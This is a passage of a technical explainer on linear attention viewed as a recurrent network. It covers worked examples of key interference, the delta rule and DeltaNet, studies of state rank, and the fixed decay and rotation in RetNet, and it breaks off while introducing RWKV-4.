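No feature map φ with finitely many components avoids the problem. For any n different keys, the n-by-n table of values exp(k_i·k_j) has rank n, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A feature map with m components can only produce tables of rank m or less, so no finite m is enough to match the softmax on every possible set of keys.

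Stopping the series early is possible, but the state is still large. For d = 128, keeping the first three terms takes 8,385 rows instead of 128. According to Katharopoulos and colleagues, a similarity based on squared dot products takes less computation than softmax attention only if the sequence is longer than d², or 16,384 tokens in this case. Other groups approximated the exponential with randomly chosen features, but Irie and Gershman report that these approximations do not perform well in practice. The title *Transformers are RNNs* therefore applies to softmax transformers only in theory.

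### Cost, speed and accuracy

A linear-attention head with d = 128 needs about 2d² = 32,768 multiplications per token, half to form the outer product and half to read from the matrix. A softmax head needs about 2td multiplications at token t, so it matches the linear head at token 128 and needs about 1,000 times as many multiplications at token 128,000.

Training with the recurrence alone would be slow, because graphics processors are fast only when they can work on many tokens at once. But the attention form and the recurrent form give the same output, so a program can combine them. Irie and Gershman describe the usual method, which splits the text into chunks, uses the attention form within each chunk, and passes the matrix S from one chunk to the next.

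Training also needs gradients, and a naive program would store S at every token to compute them. Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that the gradients can be computed from running sums without keeping all these matrices in memory. The gradient for each query uses a sum that starts at the beginning of the sequence, and those for keys and values use sums that run backwards from its end.

They compared the two kinds of attention at generating images pixel by pixel and at recognising speech. In the table, lower numbers are better.

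| Task | Measure | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Bits per dimension | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Bits per dimension | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Speech (Wall Street Journal) | Phoneme error rate | 5.12% | 8.08% |

Linear attention did better than softmax attention on the photographs, but both models trained for seven days on one processor, and the linear model completed three times as many passes over the data in that time. On speech, its error rate was more than 50% higher than softmax attention's, though lower than an LSTM's 10.94%. Summarizing later experience, Irie and Gershman write that the plain linear transformer largely lags behind the softmax version.

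The linear model generated 317 times as many images of digits per second as the softmax model, and 4,462 times as many photographs. These figures overstate the advantage, because the softmax model did not cache its keys and values and had to recompute them at every pixel.

### Three writes and a read

A small example shows what the sum stores and where it fails. We leave out z_t for now, set φ to the identity, and use two-component keys and scalar values. The state is then a pair of numbers, to which each token adds its key multiplied by its value.

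| Token | Key | Value | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (3.6, 5.8) |

After two tokens the memory is exact. A query equal to the first key gives (3, 5)·(1, 0) = 3, and a query equal to the second gives 5. After the third token, the first query returns 3.6 instead of 3. The error comes from the overlap between keys. Written as attention, the answer is

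3 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.6

where each value is multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. The third key has a dot product of 0.6 with the first, so 0.6 of its value leaks into the answer. A query with the third key does much worse. It returns 6.8, although the stored value was 1, because most of the other two values come along with it.

The overlap between keys causes the error here, not the passage of time. If the third key had been (1, 0) again, the state would have been (4, 5), and the first query would have returned 4, the total of both values stored under that key. That is correct for a tally, but wrong if the new value was meant to replace the old one. The delta rule, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought to linear attention in 2021, handles replacement.

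### Every eigenvalue is 1

The state in the example is a list of two numbers, but with longer values it is a matrix, and the eigenvalues described earlier belong to recurrences on lists. Irie and Gershman note that one can flatten the matrix into a list. Suppose that keys and values both have two components. Placing the rows of S_t one after the other gives four numbers, and the update is

| Entry | Old value | Added at token t |
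|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | S₁₁ | k₁v₁ |
| Row 1, column 2 | S₁₂ | k₁v₂ |
| Row 2, column 1 | S₂₁ | k₂v₁ |
| Row 2, column 2 | S₂₂ | k₂v₂ |

Each entry keeps all of its old value and receives nothing from the other entries, so the four-by-four matrix that multiplies the old state is the identity. The same holds at any size, so in the form S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ, plain linear attention has A_t = I at every token.

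The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and every time constant is infinite. An input from n tokens ago is multiplied by Iⁿ = I, so it contributes to the present state at full strength. When a token adds nothing, the state does not change, so every state is a fixed point. A head with d = 128 consists of 16,384 perfect integrators that do not affect one another.

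The networks in the previous section had one or a few slow modes and contracted in the other directions. Here no direction contracts, so the matrix retains unwanted writes as well as it retains useful ones. The formula fixes these eigenvalues at 1, so they need no tuning, unlike the eye circuit's feedback.

"Without input" also means something different in the two cases. The sentiment networks could run on blank inputs, which their slow weights processed like any others. In linear attention, a token leaves the matrix unchanged only if its value or its transformed key is zero. The feature map that Katharopoulos and colleagues used always makes the transformed key positive, so the value must be zero.

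The update is linear in the state but not in the input. The layer computes the key and value from the same token and multiplies them, so doubling a token's input vector quadruples what the layer writes (if φ is the identity). The state does not affect what the layer writes next, so the surrounding layers must still handle negation, which they can do by changing the keys and values before they reach this layer.

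### A sum or an average

Dividing by z_t·φ(q_t) turns the layer's output into a weighted average of the stored values. In the example, z_3 is the sum of the three keys, (1.6, 1.8). The first query now returns 3.6/1.6 = 2.25, with weights of 62.5% on the 3 and 37.5% on the 1. Overlap between keys still distorts the output, but the output now stays within the range of the stored values. The third query returns 2.83 instead of 6.8.

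For an integrator the difference between a sum and an average is considerable. Suppose that every key matches the query equally well. Without the division, the layer reports v_1 + … + v_t. With it, the layer reports that total divided by t, which is a running mean:

o_t = (1 − 1/t) o_(t-1) + v_t/t

The mean weights all tokens equally, so each token's share shrinks as more arrive. It therefore does not favour recent inputs as a leaky integrator with a fixed leak does, although its update looks like that of a leaky integrator whose leak gets smaller at every token.

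A ten-word review with one compliment and a hundred-word review with ten have sums of 1 and 10, but both have a mean of 0.1. The mean preserves the balance of evidence but not the amount. It also shrinks as irrelevant words accumulate. In the earlier 175-word review, with compliments at words 5 and 10, the mean falls from 0.2 after word 10 to 0.012 just before the complaint at word 170, because the matrix stays the same while z_t keeps growing. The mean's advantage is its stable scale. A constant input of 1 gives an output of 1 at every token, whereas the sum reaches 1,000 after 1,000 tokens.

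Even with the division, linear attention lacks the sharp focus of softmax attention. Multiplying φ(q_t) by 20 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the output stays at 2.25. On the same three tokens, softmax attention returns 2.77 for the first query and 2.99, almost exactly the stored 3, for a query 20 times as long. A softmax layer can therefore concentrate on one token by producing a longer query. Irie and Gershman describe the softmax as a powerful retrieval function for this reason, and conclude that without such a function, even an endlessly growing list of keys and values is no more powerful than a fixed-size matrix.

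Most later models dropped the division. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, objected that z_t is a sum of positive numbers, so it grows with every token and may make the layer unstable. They scaled each transformed key and query so that its components sum to 1, and found in language-modelling experiments that this made the division unnecessary. The standard form S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ, read as o_t = S_tᵀ q_t, also omits z_t, so its read-out is a sum. Here k and q are the vectors after any feature map.

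### The match with fast-weight programmers

Schlag and colleagues then set the equations of linear attention beside those of 1991. Without the softmax, they match almost term by term.

| Fast-weight programmer | Linear attention |
|---|---|
| Slow network | Trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries |
| Slow network's output for each input of the fast network | Key |
| Slow network's output for each output of the fast network | Value |
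| Fast weights | Matrix state S_t |
| Input to the fast network | Query |
| Squashing after each write | No squashing |
| No division | Division by z_t·φ(q_t), in the 2020 version |

Schlag and colleagues call this a formal equivalence apart from normalisation. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's three authors, so it is partly a claim to priority, but anyone can check the algebra. For integration, the squashing function is the more important difference. It made each fast weight in the 1991 experiments act as a switch, whereas each entry of linear attention's matrix, which isn't squashed, is a perfect integrator. The early systems also had only a handful of weights and two toy tasks, while linear attention uses the transformer's many heads and layers.

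Irie and Gershman find the same step from a list of stored items to a matrix in Ba and colleagues' paper, and trace its general form to 1964 work by Aizerman and others on the perceptron, an early learning machine. A perceptron can make a prediction from a vector of weights, or it can get the same prediction by comparing the new input with all its stored training examples and adding up their contributions. The fast-weight matrix corresponds to the first method, and attention without a softmax to the second.

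The fast-weight view adds an interpretation that the attention formula does not suggest. If S_t is a network's weight matrix, then each write is a small learning step, and reading with a query is running the network. Irie and Gershman work through a case due to von Oswald and colleagues. Suppose that a sequence contains examples of some linear relationship, each an input x_i with its correct output y_i. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights and with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights by Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ. The prediction for a new input x is then

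Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

This is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. The calculation needs a perfect integrator because every example should count equally, regardless of when it appeared.

### Gated recurrent networks that learn linear attention

The equivalence shows that linear attention is a recurrent network. The converse question is whether an ordinary recurrent network, with a list of numbers for a state, can become linear attention through training. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, showed that some can. In their network each hidden unit has its own fixed decay and receives the product of two linear functions of the input:

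h_t = λ h_(t-1) + (a·x_t)(b·x_t)

where a and b are trained vectors. If a picks out one component of the key and b one component of the value, a unit with λ = 1 accumulates one entry of the matrix state. Other units have λ = 0 and simply carry the current query. An output gate, which also multiplies, combines the accumulated entries with the query. For inputs of length d, this takes d² units for the matrix and d for the query, or 20 when d = 4.

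A more compact version is possible when the value matrix is invertible. The output of linear attention depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, so one can set the keys equal to the values and adjust the queries to compensate. The state matrix is then symmetric, so d(d + 1)/2 numbers describe it completely. For d = 4, this requires ten units for the matrix and four for the query.

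Zucchet and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden units to imitate a linear-attention layer with random weights and d = 4. They could then remove 86 of the units without changing what the network computed. Of the remaining 14, ten had λ = 1 and four had λ = 0, as in the economical version. Together, the ten units with λ = 1 also contained everything needed to reconstruct the attention layer's matrix.

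The perfect integrators are unsurprising, because the network was imitating a layer that never forgets, and no other decay factor could match it. The compactness of the solution is more striking, as is the result of a further experiment. In that experiment, networks trained to infer a linear relationship from examples in the sequence had no attention layer to copy, but they still learned the attention-based algorithm that linear attention typically learns for such problems.

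This did not extend to the older gated networks. A single LSTM layer can in principle implement linear attention if its gates are set so that its memory cells keep their contents, but the trained LSTMs did not learn to do so. A GRU cannot implement it because it cannot multiply keys by values. The linear recurrent layers of Orvieto and colleagues can implement it in pairs, with one layer's output gate serving as the next layer's input gate. Where the construction works, its basic form needs on the order of d⁴ trained parameters, compared with 3d² for the attention layer it reproduces.

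## The limits of an undecayed sum, and the delta rule

A plain linear-attention layer never forgets, so each new write makes it harder to look up particular facts, which a language model often has to do. The delta rule makes the layer forget selectively.

### Interference and capacity

In the example with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the third write disturbed the answers stored under the first two keys. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that a write can disturb the answer stored under any key that is not orthogonal (at right angles) to the new one.

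If the keys are random vectors of length 1 with d components, the dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√d in size. When a layer has stored n pairs with values of similar size, a query for one of them returns the right value plus n − 1 errors with random signs, which together are about √(n/d) times as large as the value. With d = 64, the error is half as large as the value after 16 tokens and equally large after 64.

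Trained keys can avoid this by being orthogonal, but at most d vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. Schlag and colleagues concluded that a head whose transformed keys have d components will make errors once it stores more than d pairs.

They tested this by training models to read a list of random key-value pairs and return the value for one of the keys. Each key appeared once, and the number of pairs ranged from 20 to 600. When keys had 64 components, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. This is close to the limit of 64, even though linear attention's feature map makes every component positive, so no two keys can be exactly orthogonal.

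Schlag and colleagues also designed a feature map that spreads keys over more dimensions. For two-component keys, it gives each quadrant of the plane its own feature, which makes keys in different quadrants orthogonal. Versions with 128, 256 and 384 features each began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. Softmax attention did best, though it also had trouble with more than 500 keys.

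In a second experiment, the model read 40 key-value pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so keys often received new values, and it had to return a key's latest value. The feature map had room for all 20 keys, but the sum still failed because it adds a key's new value to the old one regardless of capacity.

### Growth and dilution

A sum's state also tends to grow with the length of the text. Dividing by z_t·φ(q_t) keeps the output in range, but Qin, Han and colleagues showed in *The Devil in Linear Transformer* (2022) that it can destabilise training. In softmax attention, a small change in one score changes any weight by at most a quarter as much, whereas the corresponding bound in linear attention is 1/(4s) for a similarity s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero.

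When Qin and colleagues removed the division without replacing it, perplexity rose from 4.98 to 797. (A perplexity of 30 means that a language model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.) When they rescaled the layer's output vector instead, perplexity was 4.94.

Rescaling does not help the layer pick one token out of many. If one key matches the query ten times as well as each of the others, its share of the total weight is 10/109, or 9%, among 100 tokens, but only 1% among 1,000 and 0.1% among 10,000. A softmax layer can raise that share by lengthening the query vector, but in linear attention, lengthening φ(q_t) leaves the shares unchanged.

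Qin and colleagues use the term "attention dilution" for this thin spreading of weight over the whole sequence, and emphasise that it neglects nearby tokens. They measured it by adding up the weight within neighbourhoods of different sizes around each token. Softmax attention concentrated much more of its weight nearby than linear attention did.

They also replaced half of a linear model's layers with softmax attention. Perplexity fell from 4.98 to 3.90 when they replaced the later layers and to 3.76 when they replaced the early ones, where they expect local information to matter most. Softmax layers are generally better at retrieval, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from attending to neighbours.

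### Writing only the difference

The delta rule dates from 1960, when Widrow and Hoff used it to train simple networks. In linear attention, the layer first reads what the memory already returns for the new key:

v̄_t = S_(t-1)ᵀ k_t

It then writes only the difference between the new value and this old one, multiplied by a writing strength β_t between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token:

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t k_t (v_t − v̄_t)ᵀ

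Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms that contain the old state gives

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

This is the standard form with transition matrix A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, if we absorb the last term's factor β_t into the value.

In the running example, the first two keys are orthogonal, so the first two writes are the same as before and the state after them is (3, 5). For the third key, the memory returns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, while the new value is 1. With β = 1, the layer adds −4.8 times the key, or (−2.88, −3.84), and the state becomes (0.12, 1.16).

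| Query | Stored value | Sum | Delta rule, β = 1 | Delta rule on third write, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.56 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 5.8 | 1.16 | 3.08 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 6.8 | 1 | 3.4 |

The third query now returns exactly 1, but the first returns 0.12 instead of 3. The delta rule guarantees the newest association but distorts older ones whose keys overlap with its key. Some error is unavoidable here because the third key is a combination of the other two, so any matrix that returns 3 and 5 for those must return 5.8 for the third. A writing strength of 0.5 spreads the error over all three answers, which here gives the smallest total squared error of any state.

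Writing v_t at key k_t changes the answer for another key k_i by (k_i·k_t) v_t under the sum and by β_t (k_i·k_t)(v_t − v̄_t) under the delta rule. The overlap between keys controls the interference in both cases, as *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) also observes. The delta rule damaged the first answer more than the sum did because the correction, 4.8, was larger than the value, 1. If the memory had already returned 1 for the third key, the delta rule would have changed nothing.

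Overlapping keys cause less trouble when one state returns the correct value for every key. Suppose the layer stores only the first and third pairs. The state (3, −1) returns both values exactly. After one pass through the pairs, the delta rule with β = 1 returns 2.52 for the first key, and each further pass shrinks the remaining error to 36% of its size. A second pass makes the undecayed sum worse because it doubles both answers.

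Irie and Gershman explain the difference by treating each write as a step of gradient descent. The delta rule reduces the squared error ½‖v_t − S ᵀk_t‖², which reaches zero when S ᵀk_t equals v_t. The undecayed sum reduces −v_tᵀS ᵀk_t, which has no minimum, so another write always lowers it further by making the state larger.

### Forgetting along the key

The eigenvalues of A_t follow from multiplying it by two kinds of vector. A vector x orthogonal to the key has k_tᵀx = 0, so A_t leaves it unchanged. The key itself becomes

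(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) k_t = (1 − β_t‖k_t‖²) k_t

For a key of length 1, the eigenvalues are therefore 1 − β_t along the key and 1 in the other d − 1 directions, so the layer erases old content only along the current key. In a head whose state is a 128-by-128 matrix, each token affects 128 of the state's 16,384 independent directions and leaves the other 16,256 as perfect integrators.

If β_t‖k_t‖² exceeded 2, the eigenvalue along the key would be below −1 and repeated writes would make the state explode. Schlag and colleagues scaled each key so that its components sum to 1, which prevents this but can make the keys very short. A key spread evenly over 64 components has a squared length of 1/64, so even β = 1 erases less than 2% of what the memory holds in that direction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, scaled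 keys to length 1 instead. With the same feature map, this reduced a 340-million-parameter model's perplexity from 31.12 to 28.03.

The eigenvectors change with the key, so these eigenvalues alone do not determine how long a memory lasts. In the two-component example, writing with β = 1 to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1) erases everything stored earlier, although each step has an eigenvalue of 1. If keys pointed in random directions, each write would remove on average a fraction β/d of what an older key returns, which gives a time constant of about d/β tokens. For d = 128 and β = 1, that is 128 tokens. Trained keys are not random, and a memory can last indefinitely if later keys avoid its direction or if later tokens have β = 0.

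The delta rule is less suitable for tallies. If every opinion in a restaurant review uses the same key, the stored value follows

s_t = (1 − β) s_(t-1) + β v_t

which is a leaky integrator. With β = 1 it holds only the latest opinion. The layer can still approximate a running total by combining a small β with large values. For example, β = 0.001 and values 1,000 times as large give a tally with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens.

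### The language-modelling results of 2021

Schlag and colleagues compared the two rules on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that average about 3,600 words. Their small model had 40 million parameters and heads with 16-component keys, and it read text in segments of 256 words. The medium model had 90 million parameters and 32-component keys, and its segments were 384 words long. In both models, each segment had far more words than the keys had components. In the last column of the table, the medium model carried its memory over between segments in both training and testing.

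| Model | Small, test perplexity | Medium, test perplexity | Medium, memory carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 | – |
| Linear attention, sum | 38.3 | 33.0 | over 260 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 | 29.4 |

With short segments, the delta rule closed about two thirds of the gap to softmax attention in the small model and a little under half in the medium one. The difference was larger when the memory was never reset. The sum broke down completely, while the delta rule improved on its best short-segment result of 31.1.

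The breakdown could come from interference, the growth of the state, or both. Growth probably contributed, because removing the division by z_t·φ(q_t) raised the sum's perplexity further, to over 1,600.

When Schlag and colleagues limited Transformer-XL, a softmax model that also carries information between segments, to a state as small as the delta model's, its perplexity was 65.5. It needed about eight times as much state to reach 30.1. With 16 times as much, it reached 27.4, a better result than the delta model's.

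### Training DeltaNet in parallel

The 2021 program for training these models, now called DeltaNets, processed one token at a time, in order. Each write depends on what the memory returns, which depends on every earlier write. This made training too slow for large models.

Yang and colleagues solved the problem by rewriting the delta rule as a plain sum with corrected values:

S_t = Σ_i k_i u_iᵀ, with u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_(i<t) (k_i·k_t) u_i)

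In the running example with β = 1, the corrected values are 3, 5 and −4.8. Computing them requires only dot products between keys, not the state at every token. Within a chunk of, say, 64 tokens, the equations for u form a triangular system, in which each unknown depends only on earlier ones. A graphics processor can solve this system mostly with matrix multiplications. The product of the chunk's transition matrices also simplifies to the identity minus a sum of outer products, one per token. The program can therefore pass the state from chunk to chunk, as in ordinary linear attention, without storing a matrix for each token.

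The algorithm allowed Yang and colleagues to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They compared it with a softmax transformer and with three recurrent models whose states decay: RetNet, Mamba and gated linear attention (GLA). The last column gives accuracy at extracting facts from web pages, which tests retrieval.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Fact extraction |
|---|---|---|
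| Softmax transformer | 16.85 | 66.6% |
| RetNet | 18.64 | 42.8% |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 41.4% |
| GLA | 17.25 | 52.4% |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 49.5% |
| DeltaNet with two softmax layers | 16.55 | 71.0% |

DeltaNet nearly matched the transformer's perplexity but was far worse at retrieval. It also trailed GLA at retrieval, which Yang and colleagues attribute to GLA's state being twice as large. At 340 million parameters, where the two models had states of equal size, DeltaNet retrieved better than GLA. With only two layers replaced by softmax attention, DeltaNet overtook the transformer.

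DeltaNet performed poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on, while RetNet and GLA did better. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because DeltaNet has no decay. The delta rule overwrites only the directions that new keys revisit, so old content can remain in all the others. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a decay factor to the delta rule. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) compares its own design with later variants of this combination, among other models.

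### How much of the state trained models use

The delta rule changes which associations a full memory loses, but not how many it can hold. Each token adds one outer product, so the rank of the state can't exceed the number of tokens or the number of key components. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) proposes storing exact copies of the tokens that required the largest corrections, because a full matrix can't recover them reliably.

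Several studies from 2026 found that trained models concentrate most of the state's strength in a few directions, even though this memory is scarce. The studies measure this concentration in different ways. Any matrix is a sum of outer products in mutually orthogonal directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A state with singular values 10, 3 and 1, for example, has most of its strength in the first direction.

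- Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, add up the squared singular values and divide by the largest square, which gives 110/100 = 1.1.
- Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, count the directions needed to reach 95% of the total of the squares, which gives 2.
- Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, which gives 3.

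By Nazari and Rusch's measure, a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters used 5.3% of the maximum on average, or about 7 of 128 directions. Individual heads ranged from 1% to 16%. The researchers then removed half the components of the key vectors from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and briefly retrained it. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%.

Retrieval suffered much more. The model's accuracy at finding one planted fact in a 4,000-token text fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Weak directions of the state therefore seem to hold information that helps the model look up facts, even if it contributes little to predicting ordinary text. Qwen3.5 9B, which also has softmax layers, still found the fact every time after Nazari and Rusch halved the state in its recurrent layers.

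Wan and colleagues studied all 192 heads of a Gated DeltaNet of the same size, with 256-by-256 states, and also found that most heads needed far fewer than 256 directions. They shrank the state to a quarter of its size by keeping only the main directions of the keys. Without retraining, accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5% to 60.4%. When they instead removed individual key components by Nazari and Rusch's method, accuracy fell to 33.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The directions the model uses evidently do not line up with single components of the key.

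Sun and colleagues studied Qwen3-Next, a large model that combines delta-rule layers with softmax attention. Its heads fell into two groups of roughly equal size, one with ranks near the maximum of 128 and one with very low ranks. Each head stayed in its group throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics. This does not contradict the other two studies, because Sun and colleagues count even very weak directions, so a high-rank head could still have nearly all of its strength in a few directions.

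Removing the low-rank heads from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-Next cut its accuracy at finding a planted fact from 93.8% to 46.9%, while removing the high-rank heads cut it only to 90.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the high-rank heads store tokens indiscriminately and fill up with interference. But these heads matter more in the version trained to reason at length, where removing them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%.

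## Fixed decay in RetNet and RWKV, 2023

The delta rule erases old content only along the current key. In 2023, two groups published models that instead shrink everything in memory at a fixed rate. RetNet came from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, and RWKV from an open-source project started by Bo Peng.

### A decayed sum in three forms

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, multiply the old matrix by one number γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new product:

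S_t = γ S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ

The transition matrix is A_t = γI, so every eigenvalue is γ and every entry of the state matrix is a leaky integrator with the same time constant. A write from n tokens ago enters the current state multiplied by γⁿ.

In the running example with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 3, 5 and 1, a decay of γ = 0.9 gives a state of (2.7, 5) after two tokens and (3.03, 5.3) after three. A query with the first key returns 3.03. Of this, 2.43 remains from the first value after two decays, and 0.6 comes from the overlap with the third key.

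This recurrent form suits the generation of text, where tokens arrive one at a time. Unrolling it gives a parallel form, which suits training:

o_t = Σ_i γ^(t−i) (q_t·k_i) v_i

The sum runs over tokens 1 to t and looks like attention without the softmax, with each score discounted for age. A program can compute all the outputs at once. It builds the table of dot products between queries and keys, multiplies it entry by entry by a table of discounts, and multiplies the result by the values. For three tokens, the table of discounts has the rows (1, 0, 0), (γ, 1, 0) and (γ², γ, 1), where the zeros exclude later tokens from each output.

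The third form works in chunks. It cuts the text after some token s and splits the sum there:

o_t = γ^(t−s) S_sᵀ q_t + Σ_(s<i≤t) γ^(t−i) (q_t·k_i) v_i

The first term comes from the matrix left by earlier chunks, and the second applies the parallel form within the current chunk. The split works because γ^(t−i) = γ^(t−s) × γ^(s−i). If the cut comes after token 2 in the example, the first term is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 and the second is 0.6, so their sum is again 3.03. The three forms differ only in how they group the terms of one sum, so their results agree apart from rounding. With chunks of 512 tokens, a RetNet with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 8% more words per second than a transformer with FlashAttention, a highly optimised program for softmax attention.

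Decay also limits interference. Suppose the keys are random unit vectors with 256 components, the size Sun and colleagues used. Without decay, the error in reading back the newest value reaches 2.8 times the size of the value after 2,048 tokens and keeps growing. With γ = 511/512 the error levels off at about the size of the value, and with γ = 31/32 at about a quarter of it, so a head with a longer memory has more noise.

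### Time constants set by hand

RetNet gives each head its own decay. The default formula is

γ_i = 1 − 2^(−5−i)

with i = 0 for the first head, so the leak halves from one head to the next. For their language models, Sun and colleagues used a narrower range, from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, with the leaks evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The training sequences were up to 2,048 tokens long. The table converts both sets of decays for a model with eight heads.

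| Head | Default: τ (tokens) | Default: left after 2,048 tokens | Experiments: τ (tokens) | Experiments: left after 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | almost nothing | 31 | almost nothing |
| 2 | 63 | almost nothing | 47 | almost nothing |
| 3 | 127 | almost nothing | 70 | almost nothing |
| 4 | 255 | almost nothing | 105 | almost nothing |
| 5 | 511 | 1.8% | 156 | almost nothing |
| 6 | 1,023 | 14% | 231 | almost nothing |
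| 7 | 2,047 | 37% | 344 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 4,095 | 61% | 511 | 1.8% |

The default range depends on the number of heads. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has 16 heads, so its slowest head would have a time constant of about a million tokens under the default formula. Sun and colleagues used the narrower range to make models of different sizes comparable.

Even the slowest-decaying head in the experiments retains less than 2% of the first token's contribution by the end of a full training sequence, so none of the heads has a slow mode relative to that length. A stack of layers can carry information further, because a later layer can store again what an earlier one has read from its decaying memory.

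Sun and colleagues chose RetNet's decay rates by hand, used the same set in every layer and kept them fixed during training. Hugging Face's implementation, *modeling retnet*, likewise stores them as constants outside the trained parameters. RetNet's time constants therefore reflect what its designers expected to be useful and are not evidence of what gradient descent would have found.

Sun and colleagues did test whether the decays helped, using models with 200 million parameters. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

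| Model | Text like the training data | Books | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 26.05 | 45.27 | 21.33 |
| One decay, 127/128, for all heads | 27.02 | 47.18 | 22.08 |
| No decay (γ = 1) | 27.86 | 47.85 | 21.99 |
| Linear transformer | 40.24 | 63.86 | 28.45 |

Using a range of decay rates beat using a single rate on all three kinds of text. A single rate beat no decay on two of them, but on meeting transcripts the perfect integrators, which have no decay, did slightly better. However, decay explains little of RetNet's lead over the linear transformer. Without it, RetNet kept 12.4 points of its 14.2-point lead on the first kind of text. Removing another feature, a gate on the layer's output, hurt performance as much as removing the decay.

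RetNet uses GroupNorm to rescale each head's output to a standard size, because heads with different decays produce outputs of different scales. With random inputs of variance 1, an entry of the state matrix has a typical size of 4 when γ = 31/32 and 16 when γ = 511/512.

GroupNorm also changes the effect of the leak, because it rescales each head's output. If later tokens write nothing, decay shrinks every entry of the matrix by the same factor, and the rescaling undoes the shrinkage. An old memory therefore fades only relative to newer ones. The rescaling also discards the overall size of a tally. Doubling every stored value would leave the output unchanged, so the output reflects a count only relative to other values stored in the same head.

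### Rotation as a complex eigenvalue

RetNet also rotates its queries and keys, which makes some of its modes oscillate. It splits the 256 components of each query and key into 128 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At token t, it rotates the point by an angle tθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token that differs from pair to pair. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the match between a query at token t and a key at token i depends on their content and on (t − i)θ.

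Rotating the stored state by θ at every token, instead of rotating the queries and keys, gives the same output. The transition matrix then has the complex eigenvalues γe^(iθ) and γe^(−iθ) for each pair. Both have magnitude γ, so the rotation does not affect the time constant.

Sun and colleagues derived the rotation from a linear recurrence with an arbitrary transition matrix. They rewrote the recurrence in coordinates along the matrix's eigenvectors and got a formula close to xPos, an existing way of giving transformers information about position. Their derivation allowed a separate γ for every component, which they simplified to one per head. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes the result as linear attention with rotary position embeddings and a fixed decay.

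When a key and a query have the same content, a pair's contribution after n tokens is proportional to

γⁿ cos(nθ)

With θ = 0.1 radians, a stored value counts in full at first, contributes almost nothing after 16 tokens, and is subtracted after 31. Such a mode cannot keep a running total, because older contributions cancel one another. If every token writes the value 1 under the same key, a mode with γ = 511/512 levels off at 512 without rotation, but at 0.7 with θ = 0.1. The oscillation still carries some information about how long ago a matching token appeared.

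In Hugging Face's program, the angles range from 1 radian per token down to 1/10,000. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 63,000. In the head with the slowest decay in the 2023 experiments, 48 of the 128 pairs make less than a quarter turn within the head's time constant of 511 tokens. These pairs behave much like ordinary leaky integrators, while the others mostly encode relative position.

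### RWKV-4

RWKV stands for receptance, weight, key and value. According to the project's own history, its founder wanted to add explicit decay and token shift to transformers in 2020. Token shift mixes each token's input with the previous token's. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

RWKV-4 has no matrix state. Each layer consists of separate channels, 768 of them in the smallest model, and each channel carries a numerator a and a denominator b:

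a_t = e^(−w) a_(t-1) + e^(k_t) v_t

b_t = e^(−w) b_(t-1) + e^(k_t)

Here w, k_t and v_t are single numbers. The channel's decay factor is λ = e^(−w), so its time constant is τ = 1/w. Training sets a separate w for each channel, and w does not vary from token to token.

The layer reads the channel as a weighted average, in which the current token has its own weight:

o_t = (a_(t-1) + e^(u+k_t) v_t) / (b_(t-1) + e^(u+k_t))

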